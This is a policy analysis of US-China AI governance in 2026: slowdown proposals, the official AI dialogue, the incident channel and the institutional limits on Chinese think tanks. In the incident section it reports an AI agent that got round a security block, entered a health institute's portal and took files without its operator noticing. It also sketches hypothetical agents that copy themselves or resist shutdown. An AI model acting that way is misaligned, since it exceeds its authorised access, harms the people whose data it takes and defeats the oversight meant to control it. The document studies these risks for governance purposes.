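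Chinese experts who think the gap is widening should therefore find a joint pause more attractive than those who think it is closing. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned in January that the gap might be widening, because American laboratories have many projects they have not made public. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, a senior Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was more optimistic and thought a Chinese company could be the leader by then.

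The worry that a pause would freeze China's lag also depends on how soon an expert expects AI self-improvement to take off. An expert who thinks this is distant can expect China to catch up by ordinary means, and will see a pause as a loss. But if self-improvement is near, the country with the most chips will probably accelerate first, and a pause would keep it from pulling further ahead.

The arithmetic assumes, among other things, that the Chinese developer could keep its speed after passing the American one. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao says that Chinese teams are very good at improving on an approach once someone has shown that it works, but that too few people take the risk of trying new ones. Without a leader to follow, the Chinese developer might slow down near the frontier, which would make an American pause less dangerous for Americans.

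The calculation also assumes that both developers resume at the same speed. If American companies kept building data centres during a pause in training, they might then advance 1.5 times as fast as Chinese companies. Six months after the restart, the four-month gap would have grown to seven. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on chips and construction as well as on training.

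Slower frontier AI development might suit China in one respect, because the AI+ plan could continue with existing models during a pause and Chinese companies would have longer to adopt each generation before the next one appeared. But they would also have to wait for models that could do tasks the current ones cannot, and the NDRC might decide that this delay outweighs the benefit.

In a preprint described by The New Indian Express, researchers from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute modelled an AI race between a leader and a laggard. Besides the size of the gap, the model includes the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but restricting its supply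 of chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, scientists who convince Chinese officials that loss of control would be disastrous could do more for a future slowdown than another round of export controls.

### Washington refused as well

The American government rejected a pause four days before Amodei published his first essay. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him while arguing for raising the idea with Beijing anyway. Bessent was due to lead the American side of the AI dialogue with China, so Chinese experts could hardly dismiss his remark as just one opinion.

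President Trump gave other reasons. After the essay, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and called fear of AI a "hoax". RBC-Ukraine reports that he compared giving up AI development to killing the goose that lays the golden eggs, and that he did not want to lose the race to Beijing. According to The New Indian Express, he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His question sounds much like the Chinese suspicion that the companies had other motives.

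Each government could therefore point to the other's refusal. In Thompson's summary of the American argument, the United States must slow down but can do so only if China does, and China will not, so the United States cannot. Chinese officials can make the same argument with the countries reversed, and cite Bessent's words as evidence. Neither argument shows how either government would respond to a conditional offer from the other that it could verify.

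Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. But he doubts that a country with superintelligence could permanently subdue its rival, and says nuclear specialists find this claim hard to believe. The claim is important because Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. If the winner takes everything, almost no risk of an accident is large enough to justify slowing down, but both sides have more reason to compromise if a lead brings only a temporary advantage.

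In autumn 2026, Chinese experts had little to gain from supporting a slowdown. They would have had to contradict the Foreign Ministry, at some professional risk, to back an agreement that the American president had already ruled out. They could support an incident channel without that risk because both governments wanted one.

Staying silent also had a drawback, though probably a small one. Bessent justified his refusal by saying that China would not pause. If a well-connected figure such as Xue Lan had said that China might slow down under equal and verifiable terms, American supporters of pacing could have used the statement to rebut Bessent. Trump probably would not have changed his mind, because he also objected to losing the economic benefits of AI.

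Amodei's law may have better prospects after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although Punto Informatico notes that Trump could veto it. If it passed, American companies would have to accept a limit on how fast they develop frontier AI without any promise from China.

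## The narrower agreements Chinese think tanks recommend

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown in AI development, but they resumed official talks on AI and agreed to tell each other about dangerous incidents. Chinese scholars had already recommended both steps. Most of their other proposals are similarly limited. The exception comes from a think tank with reported links to the security services, which proposes that the two countries discuss when a developer should slow or stop training.

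### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sun (2026) writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the meeting made AI a standing item in the two governments' dialogue. Yet more than two years passed before the next meeting.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) links the gap to the change of government in Washington. The planned second round never reached the agenda after Trump took office in January 2025, but officials had already let eight months pass under Biden without holding it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points to an older problem. China's government seemed to treat the talks as part of building a steadier relationship,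 much like its earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans wanted to manage particular security risks. If so, Beijing, unlike Washington, could count the Geneva meeting as a success simply because it took place.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to the Asia Society, the US government issued no matching statement, so the American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interviews. He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". The Fudan University researchers interpreted this as an ambition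 to write the global rules.

Concordia AI reported that Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July. The talks began in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but the Commerce Ministry announced this session.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general. China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places, although the White House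 had said the leaders agreed to use the new term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The quoted sentences about the channel do not define an incident or specify who must report one.

Accounts differ on whether the channel is operating. In early October, Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that he understood it was already running. On 10 November Bessent still spoke only of an agreement to establish it, and its status remained unclear in December.

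The governments had promised another exchange by November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. They had much else to discuss, including trade, Iran and chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session on AI.

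Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is right, the two countries have gone beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mention the agreement.

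His wording also leaves unclear which decisions it covers. In a single sentence, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. An officer who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy the first rule without really controlling the decision.

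### Sun Chenghao: a more detailed nuclear promise

Sun, of Tsinghua's CISS, wants to work out this kind of detail for nuclear weapons. He would bring in Britain, France and Russia and take the principle of human control to the United Nations. He also wants China and the United States to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, according to Concordia AI.

The details matter because a president can keep the final decision and still depend on AI for everything he knows. Suppose software that combines satellite and radar data reports with 95% confidence that missiles are coming, and the president has ten minutes to respond. Both countries have kept their promise because he makes the decision, but if the software is wrong, the mistake happened several steps before anyone asked him. A red line could require people to check the raw data from two independent sensors before a warning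 reaches him.

Something similar may already have happened at sea. CNN reported in September that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. As China Central Television retold the story, the military was preparing to board the ship when an officer reviewed the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped produce it. Humans were involved throughout, but the officer prevented a boarding by checking where the report came from.

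Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. He says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can. If that is true, Sun's red lines would require Chinese commanders to accept some delay, which is more than the 2024 understanding required of them.

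Sun's non-military agenda is much broader and includes terrorism, deepfakes, employment, climate change, public health and AI agents that escape control. Officials could find something to agree on in such a long list, but it offers little guidance on where to start.

### Xiao Qian: separate talks for separate risks

Before the Beijing summit, Sun's colleague Xiao Qian warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that China and the United States could miss one of their few remaining chances to cooperate if they saw AI only as a contest. Concordia AI reports that she dismissed a sweeping agreement as unrealistic and recommended technical exchanges on testing, work on terminology, a way to communicate about incidents, and "joint or parallel" exercises. In a parallel exercise, the two countries could each work through the same hypothetical crisis at home and then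 compare conclusions, so neither would have to show the other how its commanders work.

By September Xiao had sorted these ideas into three kinds of risk from the International AI Safety Report. For misuse by criminals and terrorists, she suggests that both governments name types of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither considers acceptable. For model failures, she wants a joint technical group that meets regularly to compare tests, release practices and ways of classifying risk. For effects on society, she mentions children, jobs and education, which she thinks may be the easiest subjects because they are the least political.

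That order shows a tension in the narrow approach. A joint project on children and chatbots would show goodwill and probably be worthwhile, but it would do nothing about the risk of an AI agent attacking a power station. Negotiators who need a result before the next summit have a reason to choose the easier subject.

Xiao would prepare for incidents by first naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, then building a more formal system around them later. This is a more modest step than the hotline the leaders announced three weeks after her article. It may be more realistic, since she thinks both governments still need to build their own capacity for AI safety.

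She also criticises her own government, which is less common in these texts. Beijing, she wrote, had let the Americans set much of the agenda by not saying publicly what it wanted from the dialogue. She also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. But on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reports. The leaders met anyway, so a summit evidently does not require a calm period. Such a period may matter more for the scientists Xiao wants to bring together, who worry that attending could cause them trouble with visas or employers.

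### Cai Cuihong: conditions for any agreement

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's AI governance centre, focuses more on the terms of cooperation than on its topics. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) acknowledges that the United States still has an advantage in several fields, which helps explain why her first principle is reciprocity. She argues that both countries should share incident reports, test methods and ways of detecting deepfakes, but that China would not accept "being folded passively" into a system that the Americans had designed alone, as Concordia AI quotes her. Her article came out on 14 May, during the summit at which Bessent was promoting American best practices.

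Her second principle is a limited scope. She would discuss cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and nuclear command, but she warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or academic exchange. Her third principle is openness. She thinks governance should include developing countries and not become a club for a few powers.

The second principle conflicts with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. An American negotiator might therefore ask for limits on publishing the most dangerous ones, and Cai would regard that as using safety to attack a Chinese strength. The two governments agree that criminals should not have such tools, but this does not settle what to do about open-weight releases, the most convenient way to get them.

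### Liu Chong: when should training slow down?

Liu Chong directs a science and technology strategy centre at CICIR, the institute with reported ties to the Ministry of State Security. Soon after the September summit, he proposed that China and the United States agree on terms for describing AI risk and then adjust their response as the risk rises or falls. He thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and dangerous. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026) reports the proposal, citing the South China Morning Post.

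This requires answers to difficult questions about how much independence makes an AI system dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing danger should lead a developer to slow down or stop training.

The last question brings part of the slowdown debate into an apparently modest agreement about vocabulary. An agreement of the kind Liu describes would need something like the following four-level scale for AI agents, although he did not propose these levels. At the lowest level, an agent works under close supervision, and ordinary tests are enough. At the second, it works alone for days, so the developer adds monitoring. At the third, it can copy itself to other computers, and the developer slows training while outside experts examine it. At the highest, it resists being shut down, and training stops.

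The lower levels would give early warning, like the yellow lines in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. But a developer that would not dare deny crossing a red line might argue for months that its agent belongs on level two rather than level three.

Liu's idea differs from a general slowdown because training would slow only when a system reached a certain level of risk. Even if Beijing agreed with Washington about when a developer ought to stop, it could decide that no Chinese model had reached that point. The proposal still matters because Liu works at CICIR and probably has readers in the security services. He lists slowing training among the subjects he thinks the two governments can discuss.

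Some of his other demands fall mainly on the Americans. He says US companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed, and he objects to a few companies deciding the direction of AI governance. But Chinese developers are not fully open either. Publishing a finished model does not show outsiders the models still in training, and his question about slowing down concerns those models.

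He would not require either country to share core technology or change its industrial policy. He wants mature safety tools to become a public good that other countries can use for defence, and a minimum of cooperation to continue even if the competition gets worse.

### An incident, from detection to notification

A real case shows how much the governments would have to settle before a channel could work. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security system blocked it. The agent got round the block, entered a national health institute's portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to China Central Television.

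Suppose the portal had belonged to hospitals in Guangdong, and a rule gave the developer 24 hours to report the break-in. If the 24 hours ran from the break-in itself, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by more than two months without knowing it. If they ran from discovery, the warning would have come between ten days and six weeks earlier, but the deadline would never apply to a company that didn't look for problems. The governments would therefore have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

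If an AI agent in the United States copied files from Chinese hospitals without its owner's knowledge, the hospitals might notice first. Their engineers would see an intruder using an American address, but no sign that it was an AI agent acting without its owner's knowledge. CISS warned in its June report that governments could easily mistake such an event for deliberate escalation. China should then be able to use the channel to ask about the intrusion, and an American official would need a way to put the question to every large developer overnight.

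Next, the developer has to tell its own government. Gong Ke wants such reports to be mandatory. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would need systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on what to pass on to each other. Under a voluntary system, companies would mostly report incidents they could no longer hide.

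Then officials must decide whether the incident is serious enough for a call to the other capital. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent would be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in in Guangdong would meet Triolo's test, but it would meet Chan's only if the agent had caused serious damage. If the threshold is low, staff could receive so many reports that they miss the important one, but if it is high, they would hear about an agent only after it had hurt people.

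The case could also count as loss of control under only one of the Chinese and American definitions, because the agent ignored a barrier but its operator might still have been able to stop it. Cases like this prompted Gong's request in Hong Kong for an agreed meaning of "AI accident".

Who contacts the other side depends on the danger. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both presidents should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or something equally critical. For the Guangdong hospitals, an engineer on each side would probably be enough.

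The American engineer could send the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used and the files it copied. Her Chinese counterpart could check these details against the hospitals' own records, so an honest message would be fairly easy to confirm. But the records cannot show whether the agent acted by accident or someone ordered the theft. The message would also reveal to a foreign government how an American agent got through a security system, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect such information.

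Reporting would be harder in the other direction, for example if a gang in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital. The model's developer would probably know nothing about the attack, and China could not report an incident that nobody in China had seen. Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. An agreement might begin with accidents, because a developer can at least be expected to know what happened.

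### Two studies of what rivals could discuss

Two academic papers from 2025 looked more systematically for suitable topics. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, compares more than 40 government and company documents from the two countries. The researchers read the documents in the original languages and sorted the concerns and remedies using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI rules and policies.

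The two countries' documents overlapped strongly or moderately on several subjects. Both expressed concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems, and both supported consulting a wide range of interested groups and using AI itself to improve safety. This supports Xiao's view that the two sides could compare tests, since engineers on both sides already try to measure reliability.

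The study is better evidence of where talks could begin than of what they could achieve, because a government or company may not be willing to give up anything for what it puts in writing. Two documents can also use "reliability" differently, one to mean that a chatbot gives correct answers and the other to mean that a system obeys its operators.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examined the dangers of working together. They considered why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies in the past, along with existing US–China cooperation on AI. They then asked whether joint research in a given area could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They judged that research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols might be suitable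 for cooperation.

Verification is a notable choice because the lack of it is one of the strongest objections to a slowdown. Neither country would have to agree to a limit for American and Chinese engineers to develop a way to prove how much computing power a training run used. If the method worked, a limit would be easier to negotiate later. However, the paper relies on argument and past cases, and no joint project between the two governments has yet tested its conclusion.

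### What each agreement would cost

The questions in that paper also help explain why a slowdown is much harder to agree on than the narrower measures. The entries below are inferences from the proposals, because the governments have published few details.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What it must reveal | What it could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The option of keeping a serious failure quiet | When and where the incident happened, and what it is doing about it | It avoids embarrassment, or passes off an attack as an accident |
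| Evaluation exchanges | Some of its lead in testing | Its test methods, and perhaps what its models can do | It learns the other side's tests and shares little in return |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | The option of letting a machine decide on a launch | Nothing under the 2024 wording, but parts of its command system if the promise becomes more detailed | A faster response, at a greater risk of accidental war |
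| Coordinated slowdown | Months of progress, revenue and perhaps a chance to overtake | Its largest training runs, its computing power and some of its research | A lead over a rival that is holding back |

The promise not to let a machine decide to launch nuclear missiles is the easiest to keep. A government that secretly broke it would endanger itself, so it has little reason to cheat. But the promise changes little if neither country intended to automate the decision.

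A country that cheats on an incident channel by not reporting an accident gains little and usually does limited harm, because the other country is mostly where it would have been without the channel. The exception is that too much trust in the channel could make a crisis worse. If American commanders come to expect a call after every Chinese accident, they may take silence as proof that a failure in their networks is an attack.

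Evaluation exchanges can risk revealing a country's own capabilities. According to the Asia Society's account of the American system, security agencies are building a test of models' cyberattack abilities under an executive order of June 2026. The test is classified because publishing its thresholds could reveal what American hackers can do, so the United States is very unlikely to share it with China. The Asia Society suggests that exchanges on biological and nuclear risks may be easier, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread to others.

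Even there, the questions in a good test can be dangerous, since they show which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Experts could exchange the test procedure without the questions. They might agree on how many attempts a model gets, how much human help it receives and what score should cause concern. Each country would then test its own models in secret and tell the other which level they had reached, and each would have to trust the other's report.

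Trusting the other side to honour a slowdown in AI development could be risky. A country that cheated would gain a direct advantage over the one that kept its promise, and the other country might not find out until the new model appeared.

This gives Chinese scholars a practical reason, apart from any political caution, to recommend the smaller agreements first, but these agreements do less. An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and comparing tests does not require anyone to act on the results.

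Some Americans hope that small agreements will lead to a larger one. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the governments to raise the subject of slowing down in the September talks, starting with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns. Those first steps closely resemble Liu's common terms and Xiao's technical group. Chinese officials who suspect that the steps are meant to lead to a larger agreement might become more reluctant to take them, though Liu evidently did not think slowing down was too dangerous to mention.

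### Would Beijing bargain in good faith?

Many people in Washington doubt that China would keep even a narrow promise, and they have evidence. The Asia Society, which favours talks, mentions Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure, the copying of American models through distillation, and long-standing concerns about stolen technology. An official who regularly deals with Chinese hacking of water systems would put little trust in an agreement not to attack hospitals with AI.

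Existing hotlines are not encouraging either. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. China later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. If China answers calls only when relations are good, an incident channel will fail in a crisis.

Chinese texts can also make safety talks look like a means to another end. The Fudan University researchers call chips the most consequential and most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. An American sceptic could read this as a demand for better chips in return for talks that China should want anyway.

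Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But he also told a panel covered by VOA that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

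One reply to the sceptics is that the narrow agreements mostly rely on self-interest. Geoffrey Hinton made this argument on China Central Television, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the 1950s to avoid a nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. The argument is strong for an escaped agent or a terrorist with a biological weapon, but weaker for cyberattacks, which the American and Chinese governments both carry out themselves and may not want to give up.

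Chinese officials could also raise doubts about the Americans. Washington let the Geneva channel lapse and tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to AFP, Trump wrote before the September summit that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". A Chinese negotiator might also reasonably wonder whether the next administration would honour any agreement this one signed.

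The objection is strongest against agreements in which a lie is valuable and hard to detect, so it counts heavily against a slowdown and somewhat against evaluation exchanges. It counts less against an incident channel, because the country that suffers the incident can check a report against its own records. The governments can also easily test whether the other side answers. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline have sent each other test messages around the clock for decades. American and Chinese engineers could do the same with reports of invented AI accidents, including one sent in the middle of the night and one sent in the week after new sanctions.

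## What limits the advice these organisations can give

A Chinese scholar who wanted to recommend more than an incident channel would have to consider who supervises her institute, who pays for the work, whether she may travel to present it, and what the Foreign Ministry has already said. She would also need companies to share information and American readers to trust that Beijing had not written her paper. These constraints affect some organisations more than others. The judgements in the table are inferences from each organisation's sponsor, partners and publications.

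| Organisation | Dependence on the party-state | Access to officials | Access to companies | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Indirect, through permissions, advisory posts and state-backed partners | Indirect | Good: it wrote guidance with Z.AI | Wide on technical risks, probably narrow on official policy |
| Tsinghua's two centres | High: a public university, with ministry commissions at CISS | Good | Some: an Alibaba researcher joined a CISS podcast | Moderate, but commissioned work needs permission |
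| Fudan's AI governance centre | High: a public university | Uncertain | Uncertain | Moderate |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | High: state-backed | Good on technical questions | Good: it builds models and tests those of others | Wide for technical results |
| CAICT | Very high: an institute of the industry ministry | Direct | Very good, through the industry alliance | Wide for test results, narrow on its ministry's policies |
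| CICIR | Very high: reportedly under the Ministry of State Security | Probably direct | Uncertain | Probably narrow, though Liu Chong has raised slower training |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Very high: a State Council academy | Probably direct | Uncertain | Moderate: its scholars drafted a model AI law |
| CnAISDA | High: its members include two ministry institutes | Through its members, and reportedly the NDRC | Through its members | Uncertain, because it publishes little |

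Organisations close to the state are sometimes more outspoken than private ones. Liu, at a think tank with reported links to the security services, suggested that the two governments discuss when training should slow down, while Concordia AI, a private body, has taken no clear public position on a slowdown. An institute inside the system may have a better idea of what its superiors will tolerate than a private organisation, which has to guess and has no ministry to defend it if it guesses wrong.

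### Registration and sponsors

A private non-profit in China usually answers to two offices. The civil affairs department registers it, and a second body, often a government department working in the same field, sponsors it. Under the 1998 regulations on social organisations, founders had to include the sponsor's approval in their application, according to a translation from ICNL, an American centre for non-profit law. Private non-profit institutions have sponsors too, according to another translation, ICNL (1998).

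In May 2017 nine Party and government departments issued a policy on "social think tanks", the official name for think tanks that private groups set up. *Social think tanks earn recognition* (Chen, 2017), a report for the state newspaper China Daily, presented the policy as strong support for organisations that the government had once marginalised. For example, their foreign staff might get public health insurance. The policy also requires a social think tank to report its large publications, forums and meetings to its sponsor, accept foreign donations only from legal sources, and publish information about its funding (China Development Brief, *Chinese government issues new policy on think tanks*).

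Under Chongqing's 2018 rules, sponsors closely supervise social think tanks. They oversee political education, finances, staffing, seminars, foreign contacts and overseas donations. The think tank's own Party organisation gives its opinion on important decisions, major spending, large donations and foreign activities. Starting a journal, website or social media account requires approval under the relevant regulations. Beijing's rules may differ.

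The sponsor has little reason to take risks. Under the Party's think-tank policy, whoever manages a think tank is responsible for it, so an official at the sponsoring body could get into trouble over a report that embarrassed a minister, and would probably gain much less from one that proved right. If the think tank's director needs the official's approval for the next conference, the official can hold back a report without banning it, by asking whether this is a good time to publish.

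It is unclear whether any of this applies to Concordia AI. China Focus calls it a Beijing-registered social enterprise, which could mean either a company or a non-profit. If it is a company, it might have no such sponsor and no duty to publish its donors, which would be consistent with the lack of public information about its funding. Even then, it would need permission from others for much of its work, including its forums at a conference that the premier has opened.

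### Foreign money

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations took effect in January 2017 and covers foreign foundations and think tanks. NPC Observer's *Managing the Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organizations in Mainland China* (2016) reports that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, drafted the law. The police also register the foreign organisations and can inspect their offices, question people and examine bank accounts.

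The National People's Congress' *Administration of Activities of Overseas Nongovernmental Organizations in the Mainland of China* (2016) gives an American foundation two ways to fund, for example, a workshop in Beijing on how a coordinated slowdown might work. It can open a registered office, which requires approval from a Chinese supervising organisation and then from the police. The office must submit its plans and budget every year. Or the foundation can hold the workshop as a "temporary activity" with a Chinese partner, which must get any approvals that state rules require and then send the police the agreement, the funding sources and its bank details 15 days in advance.

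A foreign foundation's money has to go through its office's registered account or its partner's account. The law puts Chinese recipients at risk as well as foreign donors. If the foundation skips the required steps and a Chinese institute knowingly accepts its money, the police can confiscate the funds and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days.

The subject of the workshop could be a larger obstacle than the paperwork. The law forbids foreign groups to fund "political activities" but does not define the term. A workshop on limiting a technology that the government wants to spread through the economy might count as political, and the partner would have to ask to find out. A cautious partner would suggest a workshop on testing methods instead, which the foundation would probably accept. An outsider reading the programme later would see Chinese experts discussing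 a narrow subject and would not see that anyone had proposed a broader one.

The law still allows several forms of cooperation. It leaves academic exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities to other regulations, which helps Tsinghua and Fudan, though these exchanges must not harm China's security or national interests. State bodies, public institutions and social organisations can be partners for temporary activities, but companies are not on the list. If Concordia AI is a company, it may find it harder than a university centre to host a foreign-funded event.

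Foreign foundations can also pay for meetings outside the mainland, where the law does not apply. This may be one reason so many of the dialogues take place in cities such as Munich, Venice and London, though neutral ground also has diplomatic advantages.

### The Party's policy on think tanks

In January 2015 the Party and the State Council issued their main policy on think tanks, available in English from DigiChina as *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks* (2015). Its principle is "Party management of think tanks", and it defines their purpose as serving Party and government decisions. Supervising departments must ensure that everything a think tank does conforms to the Party line. Think tanks need permission to make public any research that a Party committee or government body has commissioned.

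But the policy also gives think tanks a larger role. It encourages scholars to debate competing proposals, asks ministries to respond to the advice they receive, and calls for simpler approval of conferences and exchanges with foreigners. Hayward (2018), in *Rise of China's new think tanks*, reports that think tanks grew dramatically in this period in number, in types and sources of funds, and in prominence in policymaking. Hayward adds that many Western observers remained sceptical because the think tanks lacked independence from the government.

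The policy summarises the arrangement as "research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline". In principle, scholars may study anything but must be careful about what they tell the public. If institutes follow this rule, their internal reports should cover more than their published essays. In practice, research probably has some forbidden zones too, because scholars have less reason to spend two years on a subject they can never publish on.

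The policy also influences which subjects scholars choose. It directs think tanks to work on what the Party and government urgently need, and ministries to announce those needs and buy the research. In 2026 an institute could expect much more official interest in AI incidents, which the governments were negotiating about, than in a slowdown, which the Foreign Ministry had already rejected. A director with a small staff and a limited budget could therefore leave the slowdown unstudied without disapproving of it.

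Universities are also subject to a Party policy on ideological work in higher education, which DigiChina has translated as *Opinions Concerning Further Strengthening and Improving Propaganda and Ideology Work*. The centres at Tsinghua and Fudan therefore face political supervision as well as academic review.

### Permission to travel

Foreign travel has become harder for AI specialists, although the 2015 policy was supposed to make it easier. In March 2025 Table.Media's *Tech race* (2025) reported that China was advising its top AI researchers not to visit the United States, for fear of leaks and arrests. Those who went anyway had to disclose their plans in advance and submit a report when they returned.

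By May 2026 some leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Prominent university researchers and managers of state companies had faced similar restrictions for years, but Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) describes the extension to the private sector as new. Officials decide whom to restrict based on people's importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

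*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in September the authorities began to require travel approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives as well. New rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The reports on approvals rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover.

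The travel restrictions seem intended to prevent technology leaks, and nothing suggests that officials wanted to stop safety dialogues. But they could affect the dialogues considerably, because they apply most strictly to engineers, who are already scarce at Track 2 meetings. Someone who knows how a DeepSeek model behaves in training may be unable to attend a meeting in Munich, though a professor of international relations probably still can. Some meetings could move to China, but their foreign funders would then have to comply with the law on overseas organisations.

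A traveller who has to report to the authorities afterwards will also speak more carefully. She may avoid discussing a slowdown even over dinner, because a colleague might mention it in a report.

### The cost of contradicting an official position

There seems to be no public case of a Chinese expert losing a post for supporting a slowdown in AI development, so the risk is hard to measure. The likely penalties are milder than dismissal. A ministry might stop commissioning the expert's research, a committee might not renew their membership, or permission to travel might come too late. These penalties would deter many people, especially since a public statement is unlikely to change policy.

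Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of three senior scientists, argues that Chinese intellectuals have considerable leeway to comment on their own fields until the leadership settles on a clear opinion. After that, sensible people avoid contradicting it, and a prominent scientist may repeat a message officials have given him. The Foreign Ministry responded quickly to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which left Chinese experts little time to comment freely.

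Evidence from the Chinese media suggests that experts could discuss the danger of AI more freely than criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Most summarised the essays seriously, including their warnings about losing control. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news service translated nearly all of an essay by Amodei but left out the paragraph that named the Party as a threat.

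Duff thinks the writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, because the original essays were freely available in China and some articles addressed the criticism. He found no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI as of May 2026. That was four months before the argument over pacing, so the subject may have become more sensitive since.

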